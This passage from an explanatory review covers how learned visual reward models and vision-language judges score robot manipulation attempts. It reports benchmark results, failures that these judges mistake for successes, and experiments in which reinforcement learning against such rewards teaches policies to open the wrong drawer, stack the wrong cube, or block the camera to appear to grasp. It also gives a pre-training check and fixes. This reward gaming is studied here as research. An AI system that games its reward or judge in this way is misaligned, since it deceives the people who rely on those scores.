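In 28 of the tasks, some attempts got further than others. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of these tasks, compared with 44% for a random choice. The figure was 75% for Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model with 27 billion parameters, but only 38% for TOPReward.

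Final scores are also useful for filtering data. Among the 10% of attempts that RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter version scored highest, 93% were fully complete, compared with 47% of a random sample. Among the 10% that Robometer scored highest, 100% were fully complete.

The models differ more on failures that look like successes. Liang and colleagues took 34 failed attempts from the first two groups in the table and counted how many each model scored at least as high as a typical success on the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 72% for VLAC-8B.

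Ranking attempts is easier than deciding whether a single attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on that yes-or-no question, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. Models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 when it depended on contact, as in assembling parts that must fit together. These models are older than the best ones in RRM-Bench-1K, so newer models may score higher.

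Models have also misjudged attempts to open a drawer, which should be one of the easier cases. *RoboReward* shows an attempt in which the arm collapsed to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave that attempt 5 out of 5, and gave 2 out of 5 to one that opened the drawer.

### Noticing lost progress

To test whether scores follow progress during an attempt, Liang and colleagues compared the models' scores from one second to the next. True progress changed on 17,381 of these steps, and on 1,702 of them, or 9.8%, it fell. Precision is the share of a model's predicted falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that it predicted. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

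F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

RoboReward-4B had a precision of 0.209 and a recall of 0.044, so it detected about 75 of the 1,702 falls, and its F1 was 0.072. Predicting a fall at every step would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.098 and an F1 of 0.18. Yet RoboReward-4B's VOC was 0.807, one of the highest among the specialised models.

The table compares several evaluators, each using one camera. The last column is Kendall's τ. (VOC here uses the ordinary correlation between score and time instead of the rank correlation, but a clock still gets 1.)

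| Evaluator | VOC | F1 for falls | Ranking of finished attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.354 | 0.646 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.252 | 0.572 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.366 | 0.695 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.214 | 0.473 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.072 | 0.314 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.272 | 0.261 |
| Robo-Dopamine-3B | 0.324 | 0.202 | 0.113 |

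RoboReward's low F1 is partly due to how the benchmark used it. The model is meant to grade finished attempts, but Liang and colleagues had it grade 16 progressively longer parts of each video and filled in the scores between them. With only five grades available, its output did not change on 73% of the steps. This is a good reason not to use its grades as a step-by-step reward, but it doesn't count against using the model to sort finished attempts.

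Most of the other specialised models had the opposite problem and predicted too many falls. On steps where the robot was making progress, the median specialised model predicted a fall 25% of the time.

Robometer's results suggest that testing on reversed video is not enough. It was trained partly on rewound recordings and scored 0.89 on Liu and colleagues' forwards-and-backwards test, but its F1 for real falls was only 0.214. The two measures aren't directly comparable, though, because the F1 score requires correct answers second by second.

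Whether a model notices a fall in progress also depends on the cause. General-purpose VLMs often lowered their scores after the robot dropped something, but hardly reacted when it put an object in the wrong place. In one video, the robot released a product into the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress. When progress fell because an earlier achievement was lost, Robometer detected 55% of the falls, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. These percentages are rough because they come from 66 falls in only seven attempts.

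Liu and colleagues tested whether the models' scores depend on the instruction. They had each model score successful videos under the correct instruction and four altered ones, which changed the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. A model passed on a video if the correct instruction produced the largest rise in score, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. Flora passed on 70% of videos and GPT-6.1 Sol on 47%. The original 8-billion-parameter Robo-Dopamine passed on only 1%, even though it gave successes higher final scores than failures in 80% of pairs. More than half the time, its score did not change when the instruction did. Liu and colleagues suggest that it relies on the reference demonstration it receives and largely ignores the instruction.

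The recordings also include failed attempts to correct a mistake. A good score should fall at the mistake, rise while the robot tries to fix it, and fall again when the fix fails. Several models produced the rise more often than the final fall, which means they raised the score for an attempt without accounting for its result.

### When the camera cannot see

More than a third of the benchmark's videos show only part of the evidence needed to judge the task, or none of it. Liang and colleagues found that 24 of 26 evaluators had a lower macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls) on such views than on clear views of the same attempts, by up to 0.129.

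In one successful attempt, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed the drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which did not show the bottle opener going in. A low score can therefore mean that the robot failed or that the camera did not show its success.

None of the 27 evaluators had a way to report that it couldn't judge a video. On 22 videos with no visible evidence of the task, six of the seven VLMs reported progress on 55% to 99% of steps when they compared two frames at a time. The prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers, which makes this result less damning. When the same VLMs received the whole video and gave percentages, their scores stayed nearly constant, which is arguably the right response. The benchmark doesn't show whether a VLM would use a "cannot tell" option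 well.

### Agreement with human judges

RRM-Bench-1K scores what the robot achieved, but people also care about how it did the task. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), an ICML paper, compared human judgements with those of three reward models: ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, and the shuffled-frame method GVL running on GPT-5.

The human judgements came from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run different policies on the same task with a real robot and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues used 723 tasks with two to six attempts each. They added up each model's rewards over an attempt and counted how often the model ranked a pair of attempts in the same order as the person did.

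Agreement was 0.72 to 0.77 for picking up and placing objects, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It fell to the low to mid 0.6s for turning objects and for pouring, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for using tools. The tool-use figures are less certain because they come from 47 tasks, compared with 427 for picking and placing. Adding up rewards may also favour long attempts. For instance, 80 steps averaging a reward of 0.4 total 32, while 50 steps averaging 0.5 total 25.

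In two recordings, the models rewarded a robot for moving towards its goal despite a collision or a spill. In the first, which Tian and colleagues made on their own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In the second, a robot had to pour nuts from a cup onto a plate and spilled some outside it. GVL and ReWiND kept raising their scores during the spill.

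### Would recordings of bad behaviour help?

Tian and colleagues argue that these models need more recordings of bad robot behaviour. Public robot datasets contain few failures, partly because imitation learning has little use for them and researchers filter them out. Bad text for training a language model is easy to produce, but a robot's failures can break hardware, and artificial failures are an imperfect substitute. Tian and colleagues therefore want laboratories and companies to keep the failures they already record.

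They tested the idea by adding examples to GVL's prompt in three steps:

1. Descriptions of common failures at the task, which a language model summarised from the RoboArena evaluators' comments, made little or no difference.
2. Adding images from real failed attempts improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing, but not on the hardest ones.
3. Adding a score for each moment of a failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

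This is encouraging, but it does not show that the examples of bad behaviour caused the improvement. The test did not compare them with an equal number of successful examples, and Ma, Hejna and colleagues had already found that one ordinary example recording improves GVL's scores. The examples also came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the gain may not carry over to new tasks. In the third step, GVL scored pairs of attempts ten times, and the researchers kept scores that agreed with the human preference, so some of the improvement may come from those preferences rather than from the failures. Tian and colleagues tested only GVL, and they did not train a reward model or a robot on the new data.

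The strongest evidence against a simple version of their argument comes from Navasardyan and colleagues, whose study included five models built to detect robot failures. Every one that could be compared with the general-purpose model it was built on did worse than that model. Training on failures had apparently made these models less accurate on new sources. One possible reason is that many failure datasets come from a single laboratory or consist of staged failures, so a model can learn to recognise how the failures were made. That would support the call for varied, natural failures, but nobody has yet shown that such data solves the problem.

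VLAC-Cut was trained on recordings that included failures and recoveries. It had the best F1 for falls among the specialised single-camera models in RRM-Bench-1K, but it scored half of the 34 deceptive failures as high as a typical success. A model may need examples of each kind of failure, labelled with what went wrong.

Another objection is that cameras cannot record force or touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these attempts well without such signals. Their reply is fair for a visible spill but less so for a part that stops just short of its socket, where Navasardyan and colleagues found that models' judgments were close to chance.

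### Do larger models, more cameras or different questions help?

Increasing model size alone did little to improve step-by-step judgement. Within each family of specialised models that Liang and colleagues tested, the larger version's macro-F1 was between 0.007 lower and 0.027 higher than the smaller one's. In Liu and colleagues' tests, moving from the 8-billion to the 32-billion-parameter version of TOPReward raised VOC from 0.82 to 0.94 but lowered the forwards-and-backwards score from 0.39 to 0.25, because the larger model's scores followed elapsed time more closely. Size did help general-purpose models give yes-or-no verdicts. In Navasardyan and colleagues' study, balanced accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.65 to 0.69 as Qwen3-VL grew from 2 to 4 to 8 billion parameters.

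Extra cameras helped more, if the model could combine the views. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments, its F1 for falls rose from 0.35 to 0.51 with three cameras. All four versions of Robo-Dopamine also improved, though partly because the single-camera test had filled their three camera inputs with copies of one image. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one picture, did not improve. Changing the main camera also changed the answers, so engineers should use the same one when comparing attempts.

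How the video is presented can matter as much as which model judges it. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 36% of falls when it was shown two neighbouring frames at a time, and 33% of the falls it predicted were real. It caught only 24% when it was shown the whole video, but 74% of its predicted falls were real. The first method suits an engineer who wants to review every possible fall, and the second suits a monitor that stops the robot whenever it predicts a fall.

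Shuffling the frames, as GVL does, may no longer be worthwhile with newer models. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a macro-F1 of 0.528 with shuffled frames, 0.564 with ordered frames and 0.621 with pairs. The prompts also differed, so frame order may not explain the whole difference. For comparison, a program that always predicts progress scores 0.474, which beats half of the specialised single-camera models.

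## What happens when a robot is trained against a learned visual reward?

A robot can learn to look successful on camera without doing its task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced Christiano and colleagues' work on learning from comparisons, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people comparing clips could not judge depth well from the image, and the reward model learned from their mistaken choices. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

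That failure was easy to spot because the robot never grasped anything. A bad habit is harder to notice in a robot that is also getting better at its task, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CRITICHACK* when they trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet.

### Success and the wrong drawer rise together

The cabinet's upper drawer was already partly open at the start. Luo and colleagues sorted attempts by the drawers' exact positions in the simulator, which the reward models did not receive:

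- **Success:** the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open.
- **Wrong-object failure:** the task fails, and the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimetres further.
- **Other failure:** anything else, usually an attempt that makes little progress.

The experiments started with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise, in several steps, into a short sequence of movements. The policy had learned from demonstrations. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time, failed by choosing the wrong object 14.1% of the time, and failed in other ways 68.7% of the time. Each training run then trained this policy with reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts.

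One reward was the probability that the task was done, as estimated by Robometer from eight video frames. Another was RoboReward-8B's grade. A third followed the online training method published with Robometer, which adds up progress scores until the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Control runs used true completion, which is the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 millimetres. The table shows changes in percentage points.

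| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published method | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five runs trained with Robometer. Wrong-object failures rose 9.2 points more than in runs rewarded for true completion (p = 0.008), and the gap was 8.3 points when three more runs with each reward were included (p = 0.0002). All runs used the same starting policy and learning algorithm, so the reward caused the difference. Success rose from 17% to 27% with Robometer, so an engineer who tracked only success might have concluded that the reward worked.

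Most of the extra wrong-object failures came from attempts that had previously failed in other ways. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting policy, one already partly trained on learned rewards, and compared the same test situations before and after five Robometer runs. Of the attempts that had previously failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

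They also ran policies from the first experiment, without further training, on a real Franka arm in a full-size copy of the simulated scene. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, while the difference in success between the two trained policies could easily be due to chance. This shows that a habit learned in simulation carries over to a real arm, but it does not test what happens when the real arm is itself trained with Robometer as the reward.

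### Why the reward model looked accurate

A common measure of a success detector is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Robometer's AUROC on the first starting policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks good.

However, it was 0.914 for successes against other failures and only 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures, which is close to guessing. Just 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures, so they counted for little in the total:

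(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Luo and colleagues looked for the cause of Robometer's errors by taking videos from before and after training and rescoring them with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02 for every outcome. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, compared with 0.60 for those that had opened the top one. So Robometer's scores distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but depended little on which drawer the instruction named.

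Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues took those instructions from other tasks in a very large and varied dataset, so probably few of them were wrong only about which of several similar objects the robot moved. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples with that specific error.

### The KL penalty and the outcomes that grow

A common penalty for moving away from the starting policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

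KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(τ) log [π(τ)/π₀(τ)]

The sum is over trajectories τ, π₀ is the starting policy and π is the new one. The divergence is 0 if the two policies behave identically. It is about 6.9 if the new policy always does something that the starting policy does once in 1,000 attempts. Training with a KL penalty maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started.

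This problem has an exact solution. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one trajectory to another must bring no gain, so r(τ) − β log [π(τ)/π₀(τ)] must have the same value for every trajectory. Rearranging gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy therefore multiplies the probability of each trajectory by a factor that grows with its reward.

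When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the share of attempts with a given outcome becomes approximately

new share ≈ old share × [1 + (mean reward for that outcome − mean reward overall)/β]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it is compared with. A wrong-object failure can become more common even if it scores no higher than a success, as long as it scores higher than the mostly low-scoring attempts it replaces.

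Robometer's mean score for the first starting policy's attempts was 0.32 overall, 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. The table shows the result for β = 0.5, which multiplies each share by exp(2r) before rescaling.

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean reward | exp(2r) | New share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
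| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

The five Robometer runs ended close to this, at about 27%, 25% and 48%. But the calculation gives every attempt in a class the same score, and β = 0.5 is only an illustration.

Luo and colleagues made a more careful prediction by reweighting each of the 512 attempts by its own score and choosing β to match the reward gained in training. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The average increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. One reason for the gap is that reweighting only changes how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, while training also creates new ones. Another is that the main runs limited the size of each update instead of solving the penalised problem exactly.

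A stronger KL penalty makes the policy move less far in the same direction, so the problem remains. A quarter of the way through training with the second starting policy, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7. By the end, the increases were 8.4 and 3.8.

A very weak penalty can be worse, because the highest scores then dominate. For the second starting policy, Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher on average than successes (0.70 against 0.63). In the same simplified calculation, multiplying by exp(2r) raises success from 23% to 36%, but multiplying by exp(30r) lowers it to about 15% and makes about 85% of attempts wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a simpler set-up, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to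 54.

### Predictions made before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions before training. In their second task, an arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one position, whichever cube was there.

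They made predictions for three arrangements:

- **A near-red decoy in the favoured position.** Wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, so the rule predicted more wrong stacks. They rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. Training on true success instead eliminated them.
- **The same two cubes, swapped.** Correct stacks now scored 0.73 and wrong ones 0.52, so the rule predicted no increase. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.
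- **The first arrangement again, with a blue decoy in half of the attempts.** Stacks of the blue decoy scored only 0.17. The policy made the same choice of position for both decoys, so the rule predicted that it would learn to favour the target's position. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

In the last two arrangements, training on Robometer raised success to at least 84%. A reward model with a serious flaw can therefore still train a good policy, and the outcome may depend on something as minor as where the cubes are.

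The stacking task also shows that applying the rule takes some judgement, because an engineer has to work out which attempts a failure replaces. The policy picked one position or the other, so a wrong stack mostly replaced a correct one, and Luo and colleagues compared those two outcomes. In the swapped arrangement, wrong stacks still scored well above the average of all attempts (0.52 against 0.34), so comparing them with that average would have given a false alarm. On the drawer task, by contrast, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt.

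### A check before training

The rule leads to a simple check:

1. Run the starting policy, for example 500 times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Expect trouble if the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The check took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator, a person can label the videos. On the real arm's videos, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all attempts, so the check would have detected the problem there too.

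The check's predictions were correct in all nine main comparisons, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. The comparisons involve only three starting policies, so they are not nine independent tests. In the set-up with 24 noise sequences, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 26 settings. In that set-up's drawer runs with Robometer, the gap between an outcome's score and the average predicted the change far better (a correlation of 0.80) than the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures did (0.10).

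The check's main limit is that someone has to name the failure in advance. If nobody labels attempts that loosen the drawer's handle, the check cannot show whether training will make them more common.

### Repairing the reward by re-rendering the scene

Wrong-object failures score well because the video shows an object moving in a way that looks like the task. Luo and colleagues therefore removed that movement from the video. After each simulated attempt, the program renders the eight frames again with every object that the instruction does not name in its starting position, then gives them to the same Robometer. If the arm wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new frames show the arm moving but the drawer staying closed.

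On the drawer task, this lowered the mean score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, but the mean score for successes only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on true completion. On the real arm, the resulting policies reduced wrong-object failures from 24.2% to 10.8%, with about the same success rate. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, there were no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

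Simpler repairs did not work. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not fix the problem. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre reduced successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512, because nearly all successful attempts also nudged another drawer.

A classifier trained on the simulator's success labels did work as a reward. From the second starting policy, it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score brought no further benefit. But the classifier needed 384 labelled attempts at the task, and general reward models are meant to avoid that kind of labelling.

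Re-rendering needs no labels, but it requires a simulator that can reset individual objects. It also hides side effects. An arm that opens the middle drawer and also pulls out the upper one gets the same reward as one that leaves the upper drawer alone, apart from any effect of visible differences in the arm's movement. And if the arm must first close the upper drawer to reach the middle handle, the re-rendered frames will still show the upper drawer in the way, which might make the reward model's output less accurate.

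### Evidence from other experiments

Other groups have found policies that raise a visual reward without doing the task. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used a vision-language model to detect success on a simulated nut-assembly task. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose but the robot never succeeded. The model often predicted success when the robot had only picked up the nut.

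One program repairs the reward by rewriting the instruction given to the model that judges success. It cuts a few demonstrations into clips that end at every possible moment, most of them before the task is done. A second model proposes more precise instructions, and the program keeps a new one if it leads to better verdicts on the clips. In scoring these verdicts, the program gives 100 times as much weight to rejecting unfinished attempts as to recognising finished ones. On a task of moving a can, this cut false positives from 26.1% to zero, but the share of successes that the model recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. This can be a good trade because missed successes slow learning, while false positives teach the robot the wrong behaviour.

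After around 100 attempts, a real arm learning to put a lid on a pot had a success rate about 20 percentage points higher with the new instruction than with the original, on par with a hand-written success test. But clips from successful demonstrations never show the robot completing the action on the wrong object. Gumbsch and colleagues also compared policies by success rate, which would not reveal a rise in wrong-object failures like the one on the drawer task.

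*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, in which robots started with random movements and had to learn 40 tasks, most of them in simulation, using only a model's progress estimates as the reward. Robots reached 50% success on 7 tasks with GPT-5 and on 5 with Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the other policies trained with these models had high predicted progress but low true success. A starting policy that almost never succeeds gives the learner few successes to reinforce, so the learner may well find a high-scoring failure first.

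The reward model SOLE-R1 describes in words what has changed in the video before it estimates progress. Robots trained with it reached 50% success on 24 tasks. When training failed, it was usually because the model's scores were too flat or noisy to learn from. A weak reward like this wastes training time, but an engineer can at least see from the low scores that the robot has not learned the task.

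Schroeder and colleagues created realistic failures by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations. When they trained a version of their reward model without these failures but still with reversed video, policies exploited its errors substantially more often. This is some of the first evidence from robot training for Tian and colleagues' argument that reward models need recordings of bad behaviour, though it comes from one model and the failures were artificial.

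Some results point the other way. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report that the robot learned to avoid moving the wrong object in the real-robot task where Robometer's rewards raised success to 85%. At that success rate, wrong-object failures can make up at most 15% of attempts, so they cannot have dominated as they did in the worst stacking arrangement. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. These results are consistent with the rule from Luo and colleagues, which also predicts good results when wrong-object attempts score below the attempts they compete with. But they do not test the rule directly, because neither task has a published count of wrong-object failures before and after training.
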